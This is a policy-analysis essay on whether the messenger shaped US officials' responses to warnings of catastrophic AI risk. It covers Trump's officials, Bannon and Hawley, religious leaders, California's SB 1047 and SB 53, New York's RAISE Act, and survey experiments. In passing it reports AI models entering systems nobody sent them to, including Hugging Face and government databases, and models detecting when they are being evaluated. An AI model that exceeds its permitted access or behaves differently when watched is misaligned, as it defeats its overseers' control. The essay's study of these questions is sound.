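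At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed that by the end of the year each company would form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The officials at the meeting included Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism "dangerous" and made the Pentagon's formal case against Anthropic.

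The administration conceded a small part of the claim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the administration as saying that companies would monitor the "alignment" of their models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model that enters a system nobody sent it to is a minor loss of control. But OpenAI's models had already done this to Hugging Face, so officials could accept the statement without believing any forecast about human extinction.

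Officials could also have signed the Accord without believing much, because it required almost nothing of the government. It was politically useful too, since Speaker Johnson praised the industry's principles when reporters asked him about legislation.

The episode is still fairly good evidence that the remedy the company heads proposed affected how Trump received them. On 14 September he suspected them of wanting something strange, because they were asking for regulation. On 29 September a reporter asked why anyone should trust them to regulate themselves, and Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Amodei was still among them and had not withdrawn his warning.

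The comparison is imperfect because Zuckerberg and Huang, who had not joined the call for a slowdown, were now present, and because reports of AI models breaking into government databases had become common. The comparison also can't distinguish an honest objection to regulation from a wish to protect the industry, because the Accord satisfied both.

### Bannon and Hawley

Bannon was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts *War Room*, a programme popular with Trump's supporters. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other people affiliated with Trump asked the White House to require an executive review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. In their letter, they appealed to "America First" and complained of "unelected elites", language very different from that of longtermism.

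Trump signed his order on early access to models on 2 June, but he kept that access voluntary. The letter may have helped by showing him that some of his supporters wanted testing. But Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, who had much better access to him, were already pushing for the order because of Mythos.

On 15 September Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Coxon spoke at an event that Curi (2026) had announced in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*. Bannon and Sanders agreed that Washington was moving too slowly, according to Barrett's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (2026). Trump chose self-regulation two weeks after the event.

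Trump was listening to other Republicans. Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, where Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and another host of Sacks's podcast also have seats. Bannon has no comparable post. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Basu that Trump had always listened to "a variety of opinions", and said that America's lead was widening because Trump was open to technology leaders.

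Populist conservatives had more success when they tried to block a policy. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year restriction on state AI laws from a budget bill, after Bannon and others had campaigned against the restriction. But many opponents were worried about children, copyright or states' rights, so this was not a vote on the risk of catastrophe. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

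Senator Josh Hawley has asked for more than most EA-linked groups do. His September 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal would fine companies at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing. It would also have the department prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Hawley had been attacking large technology companies for years before the bill, so his suspicion of them didn't depend on effective altruists. A year after he introduced the bill, he was still asking for a vote, and he now also plans to make AI companies liable for harm.

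Distrust of outsiders does not easily explain Hawley's case, because his colleagues know him well and he votes with them on most issues. They could easily object to his bill, which is about as strict a remedy as any Republican has proposed.

### Who founded Humans First

The conservatives' May letter came from Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI legislation and holds town halls. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that in March 2026, half an hour into one of the group's meetings at a New York church, Sacks called it "a censorship power play" on X. He was sharing an article that accused effective altruists of using the group to infiltrate the right.

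Humans First added some of its conservative leadership later. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the group was a nonpartisan organisation trying to build a grassroots movement on AI safety when it recruited Amy Kremer in 2026 to reach conservatives. Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had co-founded Women for Trump, became its chair in April. So AI safety campaigners did look for a conservative messenger, as Sacks's allies say.

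Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent, was there earlier. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account, says that he co-founded the group with effective altruists, whom its website leaves out. It also says he got the role in collaboration with the Future of Life Institute. Allen has confirmed a narrower link. According to AIChief, he told *The Verge* that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited him to a meeting in New Orleans. The meeting was part of work on a shared declaration about AI, which the head of the American Federation of Teachers also helped draft.

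The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signers of the May letter. The institute has a modest tie to effective altruism, because most of its wealth came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin rather than from Open Philanthropy.

It is unclear who funds Humans First. Its known connections to effective altruists are through a shared campaign and that campaign's allies. These make it reasonable to ask whether effective altruists control the group, but they don't prove it. Evidence of a large grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would make the charge much stronger.

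Even a grant wouldn't show that Allen and Kremer are repeating someone else's opinions. In 2023 Allen published a book against transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. He would probably be warning about AI now even if effective altruism had never existed. Kremer's involvement is weaker evidence of independent judgement, because the group sought her out for her audience.

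Other conservatives accused the group of allegiance to the left. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, wrote that it was using a leftist network to organise protests against data centres, and Curtis (2026) made a similar charge in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Critics used associations with both leftists and effective altruists to argue that the group's conservatism was fake. A broad coalition could contain both, though people who fight data centres over electricity bills have little in common with effective altruists concerned about future generations.

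### How far the label spread

If critics call people effective altruists because those people warn about AI, then officials' dislike of "effective altruists" would show only that they dislike the warning, not why they reject it.

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in its first year, and in 2022 he called a book by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, "a close match for my philosophy". His documented ties to the movement are at least as strong as Kremer's, but Trump's officials don't seem to have called Musk an effective altruist when he endorsed a slowdown. They evidently don't apply the label based on funding alone.

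*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, looks up who funded whom, with mixed results. It traces the July letter from AI company employees to two non-profits that helped organise it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, does have ties to effective altruism, having spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy, which Bankman-Fried's fund had supported.

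The evidence linking Steven Adler, who also leads Guidelight, to effective altruism is that he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and gave to a political committee that Anthropic's money also reaches. The institute's founder, Jason Crawford, is better known for wanting faster technological progress. By this standard, almost anyone in San Francisco interested in AI policy might count as linked to effective altruism.

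Wang's article also doesn't show what the more than 1,100 employees who signed the letter believed. A non-profit can collect signatures from people who already agree with it, and these employees knew the technology better than the organisers did. They were also asking the government to prepare to slow down their own employers, which would be strange if they were only supporting someone else's philosophy.

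The label therefore has some basis for Hedley, less for Humans First and very little for most of the letter's signers. An official who hears it applied to all of them will probably find it harder to believe that any of them reached the same concern independently.

### Pope Leo XIV and the evangelical letter

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope thought AI posed similar challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. This was a serious warning, but not one about catastrophe. A Vatican document published that January, under Pope Francis, came closer by noting scientists' fear that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

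Vice President Vance, a Catholic, met Leo in Rome that month. He told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he thought the Church was. No official has spoken that way about an AI safety group. But his remarks didn't commit him to anything, since American companies have no obligation to follow the Church's moral leadership.

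Douthat then asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, and Vance had read it. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had once worked for a research group that grew out of effective altruism, but Vance didn't dismiss the scenario for that reason. He said he didn't know whether the United States should pause if things went wrong, because China might not. He deferred more to the Pope than to Kokotajlo, but he treated the scenario as worth reading, and his doubt was about pausing.

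In the same month, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to Trump. Moore had advised Trump on religious matters, and Rodriguez had prayed at his first inauguration. They wanted AI that would cure diseases, but not autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knew how to control, a concern close to the standard loss-of-control claim. They also said they didn't want to slow the AI revolution, and proposed only an advisory council that would consider what AI should do as well as what it could do.

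Moore and Rodriguez were about the friendliest messengers to approach Trump, and their remedy was about the mildest anyone had proposed to him. He isn't known to have replied publicly, and he didn't create the council they described. His silence is weak evidence, because presidents ignore many letters and he may never have read this one. But if the main obstacle had been the messengers' ties to effective altruism, Moore and Rodriguez should have got a better response.

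### Compared with EA-linked groups

| Messengers | Access | Officials' tone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Lunch with Trump; meetings with his AI task force | Insults for Amodei; praise for the group when it signed | A voluntary accord, later with dates |
| Conservatives | Old ties to Trump; Hawley's seat in the Senate | Sacks attacked Humans First; others said little | Early access to models, but voluntary; no vote on Hawley's bill |
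| Religious leaders | Leo met Vance; Moore had advised Trump | Respect from Vance; no known reply to the letter | No visible change in policy |
| EA-linked groups | Fellows in congressional offices; little known contact with Trump | Attacks by name from 2025 | Some appointments and research grants, mostly under Biden |

Officials were most receptive to the company heads, whose cooperation the government needs. Officials who want auditors inside OpenAI have to talk to Altman, whatever they think of his opinions, while a bishop has nothing comparable to offer them.

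Religious leaders and conservatives may also have had different worries from Amodei. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, so officials who ignored Bannon were not always ignoring the same claim that Amodei made.

### The charge of commercial and electoral motives

Between them, Trump, Johnson and several Republican senators said the warnings served somebody's business or election campaign, an answer that covered most of these messengers.

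Some evidence supports the charge of commercial motive. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict regulation. During the same period, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was agreeing that AI should slow down, so a suspicious official could reasonably wonder which of the two men spoke for the company.

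Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public can support either the view that its warnings are sincere or the view that they are hype. Its leaked prospectus, which Basu describes, set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It would be odd to tell investors this if the warnings were only hype, although lawyers usually list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

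Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, drew the opposite conclusion from the companies' financial interests. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest share sales in history would put safety ahead of profit, and argued for mandatory standards. Trump accepted the companies' promises while doubting their warnings, but if commercial motives make the warnings suspect, they ought to make the promises suspect too.

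The electoral charge is also partly true. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group, which supports stronger oversight, had received $20 million from Anthropic. The group is tied to separate committees for Republicans and Democrats, which doesn't fit Trump's story of a Democratic plot very well. Gage counts $44.4 million in midterm spending by committees that favoured safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds, compared with $27.9 million from their opponents. Two of the populist committees targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

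Trump's side was also spending on elections. Sacks had endorsed an operation worth more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. If election spending discredits a view about AI, it discredits Sacks's view too.

Neither motive accounts for everyone who gave the warnings. Moore and Rodriguez had no AI company to protect and wrote to Trump almost eighteen months before the midterms, and the Pope does not run for re-election.

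## California's two AI safety bills compared

California allows a closer comparison than Washington, where the people giving the warning, the warning itself and the proposed policy usually all changed together. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

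State legislators supported both bills. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and SB 53 by 37 to 0, according to the California Legislature (2025). The question is therefore why the governor changed his mind.

### What each bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model and to be able to shut it down. Developers would then have had to test whether the model could cause a disaster, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Cloud companies would have had to check whether customers were training such models.

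SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) points out that the law doesn't set a standard for the plan. The law also doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
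|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice; Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project; Encode Justice; Economic Security California Action |
| Supporters with ties to effective altruism | Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, MATS, Anthropic (guardedly) | Redwood Research, Anthropic |
| Other supporters | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, a large service workers' union | The same union, the state's main union federation, parents' groups |
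| Opponents | Meta, Fei-Fei Li, Nancy Pelosi, California Chamber of Commerce | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group; California Chamber of Commerce unless amended |
| Threshold | 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Disaster in question | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
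| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; state could sue for damages | Failure to publish, report or follow one's own plan |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, the largest penalty under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's limit is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. These figures slightly overstate how much harsher SB 1047 was, because its large penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while a company can owe $1 million under SB 53 for failing to publish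 a document.

The two bills covered much the same dangers, although SB 53 sets a higher bar for property damage. Both included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own. SB 53 also lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which refers to loss of control more plainly than anything in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. It would have been odd to add this to the second bill if the governor had vetoed the first because he thought such fears were science fiction.

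### The governor's stated reasons

Newsom accepted the warning of catastrophe in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (Newsom, 2024) and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He didn't mention effective altruism, the bill's sponsors or their funders.

Newsom objected to how SB 1047 would have addressed the risks of AI. He thought that regulating only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model wasn't being used for anything risky. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

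A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. SB 53 also exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, so it depends on size even more than SB 1047 did. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this reliance on size, and pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a powerful model without being very large.

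The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Newsom cared mainly about the burden on developers. Applying a disclosure rule to the wrong model creates some unnecessary paperwork, but a release ban could keep a useful product off the market. Model size would then have mattered to him only because of what SB 1047 required of developers. But he may also have wanted to veto the bill for other reasons, such as pressure from the industry, and cited size because it was a respectable objection.

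### Fei-Fei Li and the expert panel

Newsom gave a different account when he signed SB 53, which he said built on a report by AI experts. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) calls the report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively." Newsom had requested it when he vetoed the earlier bill. He chose three academics who had made their careers outside effective altruism: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

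Li had been one of SB 1047's most effective critics. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt small developers and open-source AI (models anyone can download and modify). Eight members of Congress then asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune reported. Lovely wrote in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the letter and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited Li. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, also publicised her article in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

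This looks like a strong source cue, and politicians don't seem to have examined the source closely. Fortune reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Lovely notes that its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of strict AI rules, and that neither Pelosi nor the other members of Congress mentioned this. He also calls Li's warning about a "kill switch" for open-source models false. The text of SB 1047 supports him, because developers needed to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Li's wider worry was more reasonable, since developers also had to take care that other people's modified versions did not cause a disaster, which is hard to guarantee after publishing a model.

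Bengio (2024) answered Li in the same magazine nine days later with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He praised her scientific work but disagreed with her about the bill. Officials who wanted to defer to a great computer scientist could therefore find one on either side, as they could in Washington with Bengio and Yann LeCun.

### What the panel said about catastrophe

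Li's panel published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It said that without safeguards powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", and that experts disagree about how likely such harms are. It put biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing.

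They also argued that governments do not need to wait for a disaster before acting, just as people do not need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. They were uncertain whether those who fear the most extreme risks are right, but wrote that if so, inaction would have extremely serious consequences.

Bommasani and colleagues based their account of the risks directly on the international report that Bengio chaired, and he was one of 24 people who reviewed their draft. Markus Anderljung and Helen Toner also reviewed it. Anderljung was from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British group that Ted Cruz wanted the Justice Department to investigate, and Toner worked at a Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start. Bommasani's co-authors included Deborah Raji, who had feared that talk of catastrophe would distract lawmakers from bias and privacy.

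As the panel recommended, SB 53 requires companies to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. When Newsom signed it, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar welcomed the law as a move towards their principle of "trust but verify" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

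But the law departs from the panel's advice where industry had objected. The panel favoured independent evaluation of companies' safety claims, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. After the panel reported, legislators dropped the audits, cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed protections for contractors who report dangers. They also kept a threshold based on company revenue, which the panel had warned against. If the governor had simply been deferring to Li's panel, he might have asked legislators to restore the audits.

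### The case for the messenger

The best argument that it mattered who gave the warning is that Newsom acted differently after hearing similar accounts of the danger from two groups. In 2024, the account accompanied a bill that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had sponsored. In 2025, it was in a report from Li, partly in Bengio's words.

From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the first bill, reports that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. It quotes a claim that the centre and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name". Sponsors of California bills often help to write them, so this would not be scandalous, but a governor could reasonably have wanted advice from people without a stake in the text. He might have been politely saying so when he asked for rules "based on empirical evidence and science".

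Li's support was probably more persuasive because she had opposed SB 1047. Officials learn more when a known critic welcomes an AI safety law than when a group that has always wanted such a law does. Her approval would also have protected Newsom from accusations that he had given in to doomers.

However, Newsom chose the panel himself. If he had already decided to sign a milder bill, appointing Li, a well-known opponent of the stricter one, would have been a sensible way to prepare for it. She may therefore have given him a public justification without changing his mind.

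### The case against it

Hinton and Bengio, both respected in their own right, had backed SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. Musk, Anthropic and the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board also supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). If Newsom had objected only to the sponsors' ties to effective altruism, he could have cited these other supporters. Li's advantages over Bengio were her closeness to California's technology industry and her criticism of the bill, neither of which has much to do with effective altruism.

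Groups with ties to the movement also supported the bill the governor signed, and he could easily have found this out. Redwood Research appears on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters for both bills. The list for SB 53 also includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Existential Risk Observatory, AI for Animals and the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario.

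The two bills also had nearly the same sponsors. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm on SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for that lobbying arm in 2024, moved to Encode and worked on SB 53 there. Economic Security California Action was less concerned with extinction. Its director, Teri Olle, wanted to hold large technology companies accountable for "outsized influence and unchecked power", according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

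Anthropic's position is also hard to explain by distrust of the effective altruism movement, since the company has ties to it. In 2024 it thought that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It backed SB 53 much more firmly, praising the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic believed in the danger in both years and preferred the less burdensome remedy, and the same may be true of Newsom.

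SB 53's remedy was certainly cheaper than SB 1047's, so Newsom could have rejected the first bill and signed the second without changing his mind about the danger. This would explain both decisions even if Li's panel contributed nothing to them.

### Other changes between the two bills

The evidence of danger grew between the veto and the signing. Bommasani and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and new findings that models could often tell when someone was evaluating them. Newsom had asked for evidence, so he may have been responding to this evidence, regardless of who presented it.

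Federal policy changed too. In his veto message, Newsom cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. By the time SB 53 reached him, the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name, and Newsom justified the new law partly by citing the lack of national standards. Doing what Trump would not do may also have appealed to Newsom as a Democratic governor with national ambitions.

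Industry opposed SB 53 less strongly than SB 1047. In 2024, Meta told legislators that SB 1047 would make AI "less safe" and relied on standards that did not exist, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The state chamber of commerce opposed SB 1047 outright but asked only for amendments to SB 53. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest companies still put millions of dollars into a late campaign against SB 53. Newsom signed it anyway, so he was willing to disappoint part of the industry, at least when the law required fairly little of it.

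### New York's RAISE Act

New York offers a rough check, because its governor had no panel like Li's. Assembly member Alex Bores, who had worked at the software company Palantir, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. But it gave them only 72 hours to report, and penalties for breaking its transparency rules reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

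Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. Hochul said the law built on California's, and she criticised the federal government for failing to act.

The same legislators got Hochul's signature by accepting a lighter policy, without a new group of experts to vouch for the danger. This supports the view that the remedy mattered most. But the case isn't independent of California's, because Hochul could copy a law that Newsom had already signed and Li had already praised. She also negotiated changes to a single bill without vetoing an earlier version, so nobody knows whether she would have rejected the original.

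Three bills are enough to disprove some sweeping claims. Newsom's veto shows that an official can accept the danger and still reject the policy, and the bill he signed shows that one backed by EA-linked groups can become law. But both governors are Democrats, so their decisions are poor evidence about Trump's officials. The three bills also can't show how much Li's panel contributed, because in California the panel coincided with a milder remedy, better evidence and a less active federal government. Testing the panel's effect would have required sending Newsom SB 1047 again, with the same audits and ban on unsafe releases, but with Li's support.

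## Experiments and surveys on who is believed about AI risk

A researcher could test whether officials' reactions to a warning about AI depend on who gives it by sending hundreds of them the same warning under different names. No published experiment seems to have done this with officials or their staff. Researchers have instead varied the message they sent to officials, varied the speaker in experiments on the public, and polled many people about AI. Their results give little reason to think that ordinary Americans reject warnings about AI because of who gives them, but are much less informative about officials.

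### The closest experiment on officials

An email experiment on state legislators comes closest to testing this question. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment, which the pair ran with a non-partisan AI think tank in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral facts, and a control group received only background on the think tank.

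*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes an experiment in which a think tank emailed legislators about AI. Emails with facts raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, so it shows interest rather than belief. The emails were about competition with China and ethical harms, not catastrophe. Because they all came from the same think tank, the experiment doesn't show whether a tie to effective altruism would have put legislators off.

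Offices in states with less AI policy experience engaged more, perhaps because their legislators had not yet taken a side. There are probably fewer such offices now.

### Scientists, journalists and the effective altruism label

The best experiment on whether the messenger matters concerned AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a favourable message, an unfavourable one or none. They attributed some copies of each message to a scientist and others to a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 to 100, and those who read no message gave an average rating of 8.5.

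The unfavourable message lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The favourable message raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points respectively. Out of many outcomes, only people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge differed by messenger. With that many comparisons, one such difference could easily be chance.

However, this test gave people little reason to distrust either speaker. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority, and neither speaker was tied to a party or a cause. People may also need much less trust in a speaker to accept a figure about electricity use than to accept a forecast of human extinction.

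Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* comes closest to testing the effective altruism label. It found that people generally preferred specific causes, such as AI safety, to broader ideas, such as effective altruism, and that longtermism was consistently less popular than the other terms. This gives advocates a reason to say "AI safety" when they introduce themselves. But the participants were rating terms, and someone who dislikes the word "longtermism" may still believe a longtermist who warns about bioweapons. No published experiment seems to have attached either the effective altruism label or Geoffrey Hinton's name to a warning about AI and measured whether people believe it.

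### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Most Americans don't know what effective altruism is, so they couldn't hold the label against anyone. In Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism. The researchers estimated that only 1 to 2% really had, or about 1% by a stricter standard.

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, an earlier survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, produced higher estimates of awareness, 6.7% by the looser standard and 2.6% by the stricter one. Such a large fall in awareness would be surprising during the years of Sam Bankman-Fried's collapse and trial, so the gap may reflect differences in how people were recruited or scored.

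The few who know the movement have mixed opinions of it. In *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 adults, 51% of those who met the stricter standard for knowing of effective altruism felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. If about 1% of the sample met that standard, as in the following year, these percentages come from only about 50 people. Among those who had never heard of it, 64% liked its core ideas and 9% did not.

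Rethink Priorities has run surveys jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a sceptic may want someone else to check the results that flatter the movement. The finding that hardly anyone has heard of effective altruism isn't flattering, and it matters more here. When Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon attacked the movement in 2026, they were probably introducing most of their audience to it, and could describe it as they liked, rather than exploiting an existing public dislike. All these surveys predate the attacks, so the figures may have changed since.

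### Whom the public trusts about AI

Americans know the heads of AI companies better, and more Americans think their warnings are sincere than think they are marketing. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, just after several company heads had called for a slowdown. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

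People can think the head of a company is sincere and still not trust the company. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

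Politicians aren't obviously more credible. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. None of these polls tested whether people would believe a particular warning more if it came from someone else.

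### Changing the warning instead of the speaker

More experiments have tested what to say about AI risk than who should say it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages.

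Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

In a forced choice between six themes, one has to come last, even if all six would move people. The method ranks messages by how compelling people find them, so it can't show whether anyone disbelieved the ones about extinction. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each also mattered a lot. One odd line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

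Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on harms that people already care about and using that support to win policies, such as testing and audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This may be good advice for mobilising voters, but it is riskier with officials, who would have a new reason to distrust a group if they learned that it had campaigned on harms to children partly to get rules aimed at preventing extinction.

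People do respond to warnings of catastrophe when they don't have to weigh them against anything else. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about that risk but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

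For the public, this is good evidence against Deborah Raji's fear that talk of catastrophe would distract from problems such as bias. But a Senate committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one less day for discrimination, while a survey respondent can worry about both.

An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation tested how the tone of an article about AI catastrophe affects readers' responses. Of 1,200 Americans, some read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, some a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, and some a mixture, while a control group read none of these. The frightening article raised estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one.

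All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The hopeful article seems to have raised support about as much as the frightening one partly because it convinced readers that regulation would work. A better argument for a policy might therefore do more than a scarier one about AI to persuade an official who accepts the danger but expects the policy to fail. The student wrote only one article in each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. The student also tested many outcomes without firm predictions for all of them.

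### An hour with Nate Soares

People who think the messenger should be reassuring would be unlikely to choose Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 11 March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes, then took questions for about 50 minutes from Greg Kestin, a physicist there, and the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

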